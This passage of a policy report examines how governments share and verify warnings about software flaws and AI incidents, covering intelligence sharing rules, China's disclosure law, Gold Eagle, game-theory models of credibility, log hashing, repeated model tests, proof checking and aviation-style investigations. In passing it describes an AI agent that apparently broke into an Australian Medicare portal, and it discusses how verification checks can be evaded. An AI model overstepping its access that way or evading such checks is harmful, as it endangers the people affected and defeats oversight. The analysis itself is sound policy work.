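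Intelligence agencies apply a stricter rule, originator control, under which the agency that produced a report decides on every further release. Suppose a US agency warns a British agency about a flaw in wind turbine controllers, and many of the turbines are in Denmark. The British agency would have to ask the US agency before telling the Danes. The rule protects the source of the information, and without it the US agency might not have shared the warning at all. But asking takes time, and an automated attacker could exploit the flaw before permission arrives. The sender can avoid most of the delay by attaching a less sensitive version, known as a tear line, that the recipient may forward at once.

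### Three circles of trust

| | Five Eyes | EU network of response teams | Worldwide contact between teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Intelligence and cyber agencies of five allies | National teams of the member states and the EU institutions' own team | Hundreds of teams, through FIRST and direct contacts |
| What passes | Secret reports on attackers and flaws | Technical details of incidents, and exploited flaws that makers report | Published flaws, fixes, signs of intrusion, and help in reaching a maker |
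| Who controls onward sharing | The originator | EU law and TLP labels | TLP labels and personal trust |
| Main weakness | Other countries hear late, or only the public version | More people hold the details, and some teams are much stronger than others | Some members answer to rival governments |

Of the three circles, only the European one now receives reports that the law requires from makers. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, makers were to start reporting in September 2026 any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The national team that receives the report passes it to teams in other countries where the product is on sale, but may hold it back for security reasons. Dozens of security specialists objected in 2023 that governments would collect unrepaired flaws that spies could steal or use. Limiting the reports to flaws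 already under attack reduces that danger, since at least one attacker already knows about them.

Worldwide contact is looser. *Establishing a Global Community of Practice on Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD)* (Tommo and Murphy, 2025) describes a Japanese and American initiative to help teams cope with differing laws and cultures. China's national team, CNCERT/CC, has agreements with at least 31 foreign teams, but Cary and Del Rosso could not find out which teams or what the agreements provide for. A government that sends details of an unpatched flaw abroad needs to know whom the recipient must tell.

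### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, companies doing business in China have had to report software flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovery. The legal guide Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) describes the duty as current. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a fix exists unless they coordinate with the maker and the ministry, and they may not release attack code. The security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch acknowledged in The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* that parts of this approach resemble ordinary good practice. The difference is that the state learns of nearly every flaw before it is fixed.

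The ministry must pass the reports to the police ministry and to CNCERT/CC. Cary and Del Rosso found that the organisations with access to CNCERT/CC's database include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service, and a known military contractor. A company's report could therefore in principle reach state hackers.

The evidence that hackers use this route is circumstantial, and nobody has publicly traced a particular mandatory report to a particular attack. Recorded Future, an American security company, concluded in 2017 that the intelligence service had probably delayed publishing serious flaws in a different, older database while its hackers exploited them. In 2022 Microsoft reported that Chinese state groups were using more previously unknown flaws and named the rule as a likely cause, though Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year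 of data is too little to show a trend. They also found that one Chinese public database listed a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Waiting for fixes before publishing might explain part of the fall, but they also know of a foreign company that reported its own flaws to the ministry and received no reports in return about flaws that others had found in its products.

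According to The Strategist's *China's vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first*, China presents the rule as protection against attacks on its own networks, and the text forbids activities that endanger network security. Beijing also says that it opposes hacking and denies sponsoring attacks. The defensive argument has some merit. If Chinese security firms can read the reports, they can block attacks on a flaw before the software's maker fixes it. Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that the firms have this access.

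Companies can also be punished under the rule for ordinary disclosure. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free tool used in a vast number of programs, and told its maintainers. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) warned that the rule could discourage coordinated disclosure. A foreign government should assume that any unfixed flaw it sends to a Chinese company will reach the Chinese state within two days.

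### The suspected leak at Microsoft

The SharePoint attacks raised the concern that sharing details of a flaw can help spread it. Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program has given security companies early details of flaws so that their products can block attacks as soon as a fix comes out. In 2025 it had about 100 members. Most received the details 24 hours before the fix, and a smaller vetted group received them up to two weeks before. The Wire China counted at least 19 Chinese members, 12 of which had also agreed to report flaws to a database run by the Ministry of State Security.

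Microsoft investigated whether a member had leaked the SharePoint flaw. The first known attacks came on the day of the third notice, and at least three Chinese groups used the flaw, which experts found highly unusual. Microsoft had already expelled one Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, in 2012 for disclosing a major Windows flaw.

Other explanations remain possible, and no public evidence has settled the question. The researcher had demonstrated the attack two months earlier, and skilled hackers who knew that SharePoint had a weakness might have found it themselves. ProPublica reported that engineers in China maintained SharePoint for Microsoft, although nobody has shown that they were involved.

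Without waiting for proof, Microsoft stopped sending sample attack code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to their governments. These members instead get "a more general written description" when the fix comes out, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*. The restriction depends on the recipient's legal duties, not on who owns the company, and governments could apply the same test to one another. They would have to word it carefully, because a literal reading might also cover Europe's duty to report exploited flaws. The restriction also means that Microsoft's Chinese customers now get protection later.

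### Flaws that governments keep

Western governments also keep some flaws secret for spying or police work. In the United States, officials decide which ones through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the National Security Council oversees. The White House published the process's charter in November 2017, according to Security Today's *Trump Administration Releases VEP Charter to Increase Transparency* (2017). Several departments weigh a flaw's value for intelligence against how many people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do and how likely others are to find it. Britain published a similar process in 2018, and both countries say their default is to disclose flaws.

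The National Security Agency (NSA) said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its own review. The figure does not show how long the agency used those flaws before disclosing them, or how dangerous the remaining 9% were. Hackers obtained an NSA tool that exploited a Windows flaw the agency had kept secret, and published the tool in April 2017. A month later, the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread around the world and disrupt British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

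Under the charter, agreements with foreign partners can restrict disclosure. If an ally shares a flaw in confidence, originator control may therefore prevent American officials from telling the software's maker, even when they want the flaw repaired. Governments could avoid this by agreeing beforehand to tell the maker by a fixed date.

The American and Chinese systems differ mainly in how the state obtains flaws. The American review covers flaws that government agencies discover or acquire, and no general US law requires companies to hand over every flaw they find. Still, foreign software makers have reason to worry about both systems. AI weakens the case for keeping flaws secret in either country, because rivals can now find them sooner. Rapid7, a security company, has called for an update to the American process.

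### When repairs cannot keep up

Coordinated disclosure relies on makers being able to fix flaws before attackers find them. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that the average time between the release of a fix and the first exploitation of the flaw fell from 32 days in 2021 and 2022 to five days in 2023. VulnCheck found that in the first half of 2025, about 32% of newly exploited flaws were under attack on or before the day their CVE record appeared. These figures predate the strongest AI models. Makers are far behind on fixes, at least in open-source software, where Anthropic's public ledger marked fewer than 1% of its findings as fixed in November 2026.

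The maintainers of curl stopped accepting reports through HackerOne, a platform that pays people for finding flaws, after receiving many poor AI-generated reports, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). With good reports, the difficulty is deciding whether to keep the flaws secret. In May, a contributor to a security mailing list archived by Openwall (2026) argued that maintainers should assume others can easily find any flaw that a language model found, and should stop trying to keep such flaws secret. The message cited maintainers of the Linux kernel and of widely used internet address software who seemed to agree.

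The formula for leaks also gives the chance that outsiders find a flaw during an embargo. If they have a 0.1% chance of finding it on any given day, their chance over a 90-day embargo is 1 − 0.999⁹⁰, or about 9%. If AI raises the daily chance to 1%, the chance over 90 days rises to about 60%. These rates are illustrative, but with an increase like this, an embargo that once made sense can leave defenders unaware for a long time of a flaw that outsiders have already found.

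Shortening embargoes is a better compromise than abandoning them, especially if the finder uses the AI that detected the flaw to write and test a fix and sends it with the report. Publishing an unrepaired flaw reveals it to criminals who could not have found it themselves, and most AI-assisted attacks so far have used known weaknesses. If no fix is ready, an agency can tell owners to switch off a feature or disconnect a server without explaining the flaw in full.

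The United States set up Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that President Trump's June executive order called for, to deal with the backlog. The White House (2026) announced its launch on 14 July and said that it was already receiving reports of flaws and prioritizing them. Gold Eagle is meant to keep several teams from scanning the same software and to send defenders the most urgent findings first. It cannot order anyone to fix a flaw. At launch, the government had not said which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

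Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises about the clearinghouse were overblown but expected it to give some help with priorities. Luta Security, a firm that specialises in vulnerability disclosure, points out that the clearinghouse can prevent duplicate searches only among its own participants, and that a hospital and a bank may rightly fix the same flaws in a different order. Companies may also hesitate to report flaws. A lawyer quoted in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) warned that a bank's submissions could expose it to regulators or lawsuits.

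The announcement describes a partnership between American agencies, American infrastructure companies and open-source projects, and mentions no allied government. The executive order gives the director of the NSA a seat, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026). Participation is voluntary, unlike in China's system, but an ally asked to share flaws could reasonably want a written promise that the NSA will not use them for attacks before the maker has fixed them.

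### Disclosing what a model can do

A dangerous ability in an AI model is harder to disclose than a software flaw, because no maker can issue a fix for everyone it puts at risk. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) adapts the procedure for disclosing software flaws to "dual-use" abilities, meaning those useful for both protection and harm. A developer or outside tester who finds such an ability would tell a coordinator inside the US government, which would pass important reports to the agencies able to prepare a defence. One of the paper's examples is a model found before release to be good at hacking. The government and the developer would first use it to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

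Anthropic did something similar with Project Glasswing in 2026, but the company itself chose most of those who got early access. Other parts of the proposal exist separately, in the US AI institute's testing, the government's voluntary early access to models and the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement. Gold Eagle handles flaws in software, not findings about models. The 2024 proposal also relied on an executive order that required developers to report on their most powerful models, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No American public body yet fills the full coordinating role that O'Brien and colleagues described.

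They also warned that vague definitions would lead companies afraid of penalties to report too much and companies unsure of legal protection to report too little.

Some findings are too sensitive for any of these channels. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026), by a former head of the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, proposes a classified centre where officials and AI companies would exchange information on threats. The centre would focus first on biological and other weapons of mass destruction, because cyber defenders already have places to share information. Companies would report suspicious users and dangerous model abilities, and the government would tell them what hostile states are trying to do. At present, a company may have to design safeguards without knowing which methods an enemy is pursuing.

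Hersman's main evidence is the dispute in June over Anthropic's newest models. The government forced the company to withdraw them on 12 June, Anthropic disputed the reason, and access returned on 30 June. She argues that the two sides had no shared facts and improvised the rules. A classified centre might have shortened the dispute, but it could not have decided how much risk was acceptable.

Only US citizens with security clearance could take part fully in the centre, which would exclude many researchers at the companies. To encourage openness, regulators and police could not use what companies shared to punish them, and companies would help govern the centre. Both provisions would need outside oversight, or a company could use the centre to hide an embarrassing failure from its regulator.

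The centre would offer other countries little at first. Hersman considers a fully joint centre too slow to negotiate, and suggests links with the UK AI Security Institute and later with the Five Eyes, provided export controls allow it. She expects the United States and Britain to move further ahead of most other states in what they know. Those states would depend on tear-line versions of the centre's warnings, which leave out the secret details, so its staff would need to write them at the same time as the secret versions.

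## How a government can check what another tells it

A warning with the secret details removed is safer to send but harder to believe. If a British agency tells a Danish one that a new model can break into hardened networks, but doesn't say how, the Danes must judge the warning mostly by how much they trust the British. Between allies, that trust may be enough. A rival would want a way to check the warning, and so would an ally about to disconnect a power station because of it.

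Checks also catch mistakes that are probably honest, like OpenAI's early assurance to Services Australia about credentials.

### Why a recipient may disbelieve a warning

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that cost nothing to send and that nobody can verify. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel set out the standard theory in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, one party knows a fact and sends a message about it to another, who then decides what to do. Both know that they want somewhat different outcomes.

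Suppose incidents are spread evenly in severity from 0 to 100, and the recipient wants its response to match the severity. The sender would like a response 10 points stronger, perhaps because the recipient's extra precautions also protect the sender. If the recipient believed every number, a sender with an incident of severity 40 would report 50. The recipient would learn to subtract 10, the sender would start adding 20, and the recipient would soon be unable to learn anything about severity from the reported numbers.

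Crawford and Sobel showed that a sender with a reason to exaggerate can still convey some information, but only coarsely. With these figures, the sender can credibly use two messages, "minor" for anything below 30 and "serious" for the rest. The recipient knows only the range, so it responds at the middle, which is 15 for a minor incident and 65 for a serious one. For an incident of exactly 30, the sender would like a response of 40, which is 25 points from both available responses. It therefore prefers the response to "minor" for incidents below 30 and the response to "serious" for those above, and has no reason to lie. Three levels would not work, because the sender would never report an incident as belonging to the lowest one. If the sender wants a response 25 or more points too strong, even two levels fail.

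A government whose own company caused the incident usually wants a weaker response. If it wants one 10 points weaker, the boundary moves up to 70. "Minor" then covers everything from 0 to 70, so a sensible recipient responds at 35, and even an honest report of a trivial incident causes more alarm than it should.

The model is very simple, and real governments are rarely sure how much their interests differ. Still, it supports using two levels of warning instead of a finer scale, such as the seven-level one for nuclear events, on which a sender could easily distort its rating by a level or two.

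### Making lies expensive

Now suppose that a government can avoid a loss of 20 units by hiding an incident. In a single exchange with no penalty, it is always better off hiding the incident. If the two governments expect to deal with each other again, a government caught lying also loses its credibility. Suppose that being believed is worth 10 units a year, and that each year there is an 80% chance of the arrangement lasting another. The arrangement will then last 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 more years on average, so a government that is caught loses 40 units. Hiding the incident therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught exceeds 20 ÷ 40, or one half.

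| Arrangement | Cost of discovery | Chance of discovery that deters the lie |
|---|---|---|
| One exchange, no penalty | 0 | None is high enough |
| 50% chance each year of continuing | 10 | None is high enough |
| 80% chance each year of continuing | 40 | Above 50% |
| 80% chance, and the recipient also withholds findings worth 40 | 80 | Above 25% |

The numbers are invented, but they suggest that messages are less believable when people expect the channel to lapse. American and Chinese officials let their AI talks lapse for more than two years after Geneva, so each side has some reason to discount what the other says now.

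A government can also support its claim by doing something that would harm a liar enough to deter it, but would harm a truthful government much less. Michael Spence developed this idea in 1973 to explain why employers care about degrees. If a government says that one of its companies lost control of an AI agent, it can let foreign technicians read the agent's logs. This would do fairly little harm if the claim is true, but it would be ruinous for an intelligence service hiding an operation. A public expression of regret proves little because it is about as easy for a lying government as for a truthful one.

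A recipient can learn something from a sender's silence when the sender could have proved its account, as Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981. A government with reassuring records will show them, so recipients start to suspect any government that does not. A government with slightly worse records then shows them too, to avoid being taken for the worst case, and governments with still worse records follow for the same reason. The argument is weaker for AI incidents, because an honest government may withhold records to protect a company's methods or avoid exposing an unrepaired flaw. Two governments could restore much of the argument's strength by agreeing beforehand which records a sender must show.

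### A record of past reports

The weakest check is to compare a government's earlier messages with what investigators later found. The receiving government needs no access to secrets, only a record of what each message claimed, how sure the sender was and what the outcome was. A government gains some credibility by promptly reporting its own companies' small failures, including some that nobody else would have noticed.

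A record of checked messages must be long to establish much about a sender's honesty. A sender who lies in one message out of ten would still pass 20 checks in a row 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). A government could also tell the truth about small matters for years and then lie about a large one. The record also contains only the incidents that the sender chose to report.

Recipients can learn more by comparing the messages they receive. If a government tells Canada that an agent stopped on Monday and tells Japan that it is still running, at least one message is wrong, and Canada and Japan can ask the sender to explain.

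### Traces in the recipient's own logs

A message about an intrusion can give times, network addresses and file names, which the recipient can look for in its own records. The comparison is more convincing if the recipient withholds a detail it has found and asks the sender for it. For example, Services Australia could have asked OpenAI for the name of a file that the agent wrote to the server. Only somebody with the agent's records, or with access to the server, could have answered.

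A sender that is not ready to share a log can include a hash of it in its first message, so that the recipient can later check whether the log has been changed. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, and changing one character of the file changes the hash completely. The hash does not reveal the log's contents. When the sender hands over the log weeks later, the recipient recalculates the hash and can tell whether anyone has edited the file since the hash was made. The hash does not show that the log was complete or accurate at that time.

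The recipient can estimate how complete a report is by comparing the sender's list of events with its own. Suppose the sender reports 20 actions by its agent, the recipient finds 15 in its own logs, and 10 appear on both lists. The sender's list contains 10 of the recipient's 15, so it probably covers about two thirds of all the actions, which implies a total of about 20 ÷ (10 ÷ 15) = 30. Together the lists contain 25, so about five actions are missing from both. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations. The estimate will be too low if both sides tend to notice the same conspicuous actions.

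An agency that deleted its logs after 60 days would have had nothing to compare by the time OpenAI wrote about the Medicare portal.

Even if the sender's records match the traces perfectly, they show only what happened on the machine. A state operation and a runaway commercial agent could leave the same traces in a port's network, and the sender would hold matching records in both cases. The agent's instructions would help to tell the two apart, but they exist only on the sender's side.

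### Repeating a test

A claim about what a model can do is easier to check than a claim about an accident, because the recipient can run the test again. The main group of governments with practice in checking such claims has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The group began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025), it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the UK coordinates it.

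The network has published three joint exercises.

| Exercise | Models | Subject | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, invented details in answers about a supplied text, and ability in several languages | United States, UK, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Two open-weight models | Whether models keep to safety rules in ten languages | Singapore, Japan, UK |
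| July 2025 | Open and closed models, working as agents | Leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity | UK, Singapore, Japan |

In the first exercise, the members ran their tests on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and kept records that let them compare approaches. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch*, they found that small differences in method, and in the techniques used to get better answers from the model, could affect the results. For example, if one tester lets a model reason step by step and another requires an immediate answer, the model is answering the same questions under different conditions.

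*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) describes the second exercise, in which testers used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in five categories of harm, including privacy, violent crime and attempts to talk a model out of its rules. The models' safeguards varied in strength with the language and the type of harm. Human reviewers and the AI model that graded the answers sometimes disagreed, so part of the variation came from the grading. Institutes had to adapt translations to local culture and give their reviewers clearer instructions. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) does not name the United States among the participants, although most leading developers are American.

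The agent exercise was meant more to build shared ways of testing across different problem areas than to rank models. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

The members turned some of these lessons into guidance, which they completed for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) tells testers to score every model's answers with the same criteria and graders. But if the aim is to learn the most a model can do, testers may need to word the prompts differently for each model, because a prompt that suits one may work badly on another. They should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Another government could then follow the same steps.

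The guidance does not cover tests of agents or safeguards, although it says many of its practices also apply to agents. The incidents of 2026 mostly involved agents, so the guidance leaves out the tests that foreign governments would now most like to repeat. The members plan to focus particularly on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

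Two honest results can also differ by chance. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its score on a new set of similar questions could plausibly fall anywhere from 74% to 89%, so a second government that got 87% would have no reason to dispute the first result. Results are more uncertain when a test is run only a few times. GPT-6.2 Astra beat the UK's hardest cyber range in all 12 attempts, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would do that about one time in 20.

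A government that tests a warning it has received should therefore give more weight to success than to failure. Its testers confirm the warning if they get the model to break into a practice network, but if they fail, they may have used worse prompts, fewer attempts or a smaller budget than the sender. A government that accused the sender of exaggerating because its own test failed would often be wrong.

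The recipient also needs access to the model to check a claim about it. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, American officials could check many Chinese claims without asking permission. Chinese officials could not check claims this way about an unreleased OpenAI model, or about a released one whose safeguards only the company can remove. Rival governments would need another arrangement for closed models.

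### Checking a mathematical proof

A proof can settle a claim about software more firmly than any number of tests. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such work had previously taken experts years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

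Fuzz tests feed a program large amounts of odd input to see whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs them continuously on open-source software, but a fuzz test can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Anthropic and Theorem turned existing fuzz tests into mathematical statements that no input under 64 MB would cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, and Claude proved the statements. The results cover 239 tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

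OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, including a vulnerability in libexpat, a library for reading a common type of data file. The proofs are too long for anyone to read. OpenNET puts them at about 180 million lines, and *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts them at a billion.

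A government can use a proof checker to check a proof without having to trust its source. A proof checker is a program that goes through a proof step by step and accepts it only if each step follows from the rules of logic. It rejects an invalid proof whether a person or an AI wrote it, which is one reason Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to bring this kind of verification into ordinary software engineering.

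Suppose Britain repairs an image-reading library and offers the repaired version to China with a proof that it cannot crash. Chinese technicians would not have to trust the British. They could:

1. Obtain the proof checker themselves from a public source, and run it on their own computers.
2. Read the statement that Britain claims to have proved, including the definitions it relies on. These are far shorter than the proof.
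3. Run the checker, and have it list anything that the proof assumes without proving.
4. Confirm that the program named in the proof is identical, byte for byte, to the one they intend to install.

Reading the definitions takes the most skill. If a dishonest sender defined "crash" so narrowly that nothing counted as one, the checker would still accept the proof. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, observe that AI has made proofs easier to write, so the hard part is now deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. Their point is sound, although their employer, Runtime Verification, sells help with those decisions.

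A proof covers only the property in its statement. A medical records system could be proven never to crash and still show every patient's file to anyone who asked. Showing data to the wrong person is the kind of flaw that coding agents are worst at avoiding. A back door need not cause a crash either, so the Chinese technicians could know that the British library cannot crash and still not know whether it sends copies of the images to London. To rule that out, they would need a proof of everything the program does. Claude came closer to this when it proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a tool for compressing data, follows the published standard.

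The proof also describes a model of a computer, which Anthropic and Theorem based on RISC-V, a fairly simple chip design. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on other chips with a different basic system library, so the results don't directly cover the copy on a typical hospital server.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two security companies believe is the first published machine-checked proof covering a complete run of an ordinary Linux program on x86, the chip design in most servers. Such programs are much harder to reason about than those on a simpler system. For example, the routine that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions on the simpler system and 316 in the version the companies had to handle. The proof assumes one particular processor and no outside interference, and it does not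 rule out a crash during startup. Leip argues that people need to check the proof checker and the model of the machine only once, because every later proof can reuse them. Several governments could share that work, though a rival government would have good reason to repeat it for itself.

A proof cannot show that a break-in was an accident, because proofs are about programs, not people's intentions. They seem most useful when one government offers another a software fix.

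### What a check gives away

The better a government can check a claim, the more it usually learns about the sender. To repeat a test of hacking ability, it needs the tasks, the model and the prompts that drew the ability out. A rival could use the same prompts to make a model carry out attacks, and could learn from the results which lines of research are worth pursuing. Sharing a failed attempt to prove that a program is safe can also reveal a flaw, because the proof often fails at the spot where the program has one.

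In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considers how the British and American institutes should share information within their network. Thurnherr sorts each kind of information into one of three tiers, based on whether it belongs to a company and whether a leak would help someone build stronger systems or misuse existing ones.

| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Definitions of AI incidents, standards for tests and risk management, testing software, lessons from running an institute |
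| Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, early research results, forecasts of future abilities, results published after a model's release |
| Keep from the network, though perhaps share with a close ally | Results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights, detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

One reason for caution is that the institutes depend on companies' goodwill. If a result reached a competitor through a foreign institute, the developer might refuse to cooperate next time, and the home institute would learn less. Thurnherr expects the tiers to change, for instance if institutes gain the power to compel companies to share.

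A warning is most useful before a model's release, but pre-release results are in the most restricted tier. A foreign cyber agency would prefer a vague warning now to a detailed paper two months later. The sender could give the defensive advice early and withhold the scores and methods, but the recipient would then have nothing to check and would have to rely on the sender's track record for a few weeks.

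ISED favours somewhat more openness. It wants testers to publish as much as they safely can and to decide what to withhold based on the audience. Testers could send methods for getting around a model's safeguards securely to the developer and members of the network, and give the public a general description. If the test questions themselves are dangerous, testers could explain how they wrote and validated them and show a few made-up examples. Thurnherr is warier of sending detailed methods to the whole network, which may be partly because Thurnherr writes about the two governments with most to lose from a leak.

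ISED's other reason for withholding test questions is that developers may train models on them once they are public, and a high score then means very little. But if every institute uses the same secret test, they will all miss whatever it fails to detect. Thurnherr warns of such a "monoculture". It would make repeated tests weaker evidence, because two governments that make the same mistake will get matching results.

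Some of the conflict may have a technical solution. *Position* (2025), a paper on outside testing of companies' models, argues that both the tester and the model's owner have secrets to protect, and that existing methods are especially poor at protecting the tester's. In August 2026 Google DeepMind described a pilot of tests in cryptographically secure environments. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls these tests double-blind. The general idea is to run the model on the questions inside a sealed computing environment, so that the owner never sees the questions and the tester never sees the weights. Two governments could use a similar method to check a claim about a closed model. They would still have to agree on who builds the environment and how each side inspects it, and a rival would want proof that the model inside was the real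 one.

### What rivals could safely work on together

Thurnherr's tiers are for a network of countries that mostly trust one another. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) consider the harder case of cooperation between rivals in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They ask whether joint research would advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival a chance to do harm. By those tests, the most suitable areas are methods for verifying claims about AI systems and shared protocols, meaning agreed procedures for tasks such as testing a model or handling an incident.

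Thurnherr concedes that work which makes a model safer also tends to make it more reliable, and so more useful to an army. This is a good reason to keep some research within the country, but a much weaker objection to an agreed form for reporting incidents or a way of fingerprinting logs, neither of which would help anyone train a stronger model.

Work on verification carries a risk, because people who know how a check works can evade it more easily. A check that works only if the other side doesn't know its method is a poor one between rivals anyway, since spies may discover the method. Proof checkers and hashes still work when everyone knows how they operate, so they are better candidates for joint development than, for example, a secret method for spotting a rival's agents.

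Cooperation confined to harmless subjects may achieve very little at first, as critics complain, but it could show governments how much their test results differ. The American and Chinese governments have agreed to exchange good practice in testing models, and they could begin with an open-weight model that both can already download. Each would run an agreed set of harmless tasks and send the other a hash of its results before either revealed them, so that neither could adjust its figures after seeing the other's. Neither would give up a secret, and both would learn of any differences before a disputed result about a more dangerous model made the question urgent.

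## Feedback: what the receiving government sends back

A government that checks a warning learns things the sender does not know, such as whether the flaw exists in its own systems and whether the suggested fix works there. If it does not share these results, the sender cannot correct a mistaken warning, and the AI system that caused the problem may cause it again elsewhere.

Feedback can return to the sender through three loops. In the message loop, which takes minutes or hours, the recipient confirms that the warning has arrived and asks questions. In the repair loop, which takes days or weeks, the recipient reports whether it found the flaw, fixed it and tested the fix. In the learning loop, which takes months or longer, governments and developers use the results to change reporting thresholds, official guidance or a model's safeguards.

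Services Australia waited 11 days after reading OpenAI's email about Medicare before asking the company for details. If it had asked earlier exactly what the model had taken, OpenAI might have found its mistake about credentials sooner. In the repair loop, an office can accept reports but have nobody to deal with them. The Frontier Model Forum points out that requiring reports does not create the capacity to respond. A diligent recipient can also install a fix that does not work, like Microsoft's first SharePoint fixes. Failures in the learning loop are the hardest to notice. If a hospital's programmers repair a flaw that a coding model wrote and tell nobody, the model will probably keep writing it for other customers.

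### How several countries share one air accident investigation

Civil aviation has run all three loops across borders for decades. The country where an aircraft crashes usually leads the investigation, but it rarely has all the evidence. Another country may have registered the aircraft, and others may be home to the airline or to the companies that designed and built the aircraft. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, gives each of them a part in a single inquiry. The airlines' trade association and the international pilots' federation summarise the rules in IATA and IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026). In outline:

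1. The country where the accident happened promptly notifies the others, and they should acknowledge the message. If that country does not know about a serious incident, the country of registration or of the airline must tell it.
2. Each of the others may send a representative, with technical advisers, and must promptly supply relevant information about the aircraft and crew.
3. If the accident attracts great public attention, the investigators should publish a preliminary report of established facts within 30 days.
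4. The investigators send a draft of the final report to the participating countries, which have 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask for more time. Comments that the investigators reject should appear in an appendix.
5. The investigators publish the final report within 12 months if possible. If they need longer, they issue a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident.

An ATR 72 airliner crashed in Brazil in August 2024, killing all 62 people on board. Investigators from France, where ATR is based, travelled to the site with the manufacturer's staff and an adviser from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, according to the agency's *2025 Annual Safety Recommendations Review* (2025). A manufacturer knows its aircraft best but has an interest in the findings, so it helps that another country leads the investigation.

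Under similar rules, Australia would have led an inquiry into the Medicare break-in, with an American representative and OpenAI's engineers as advisers. Because Australia did not know about the break-in, the United States would have had to notify it, if OpenAI had told the US government. Under Annex 13, a preliminary report is due 30 days after the accident, since people usually notice a plane crash at once. An AI version should count the 30 days from when the incident is discovered.

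Annex 13 also prevents one government from blocking the release of safety information by staying silent. If the investigating country publishes neither a final report nor a progress statement in reasonable time, another participating country can ask it for permission to release information about the safety problems it knows of. If the investigating country doesn't reply within 30 days, the other country should release the information after coordinating with the remaining participants. Governments could adopt the same rule for AI incidents, with a much shorter wait.

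Investigators also recommend ways to prevent another accident. A country that receives a recommendation from abroad has 90 days to say what it has done, what it is considering or why it will do nothing, according to the standard quoted in *Monitor the progress of received safety recommendations*, training material from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. The country must also track its own progress. If it doesn't reply, the agency's guidance advises the sender to formally request a status report. British law also requires organisations that receive recommendations to answer within 90 days, though they don't have to act on them, as AAIB's *What is a Safety Recommendation* explains. Governments would probably accept a duty to answer recommendations about AI more readily than a duty to follow them.

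### Late reports and slow replies

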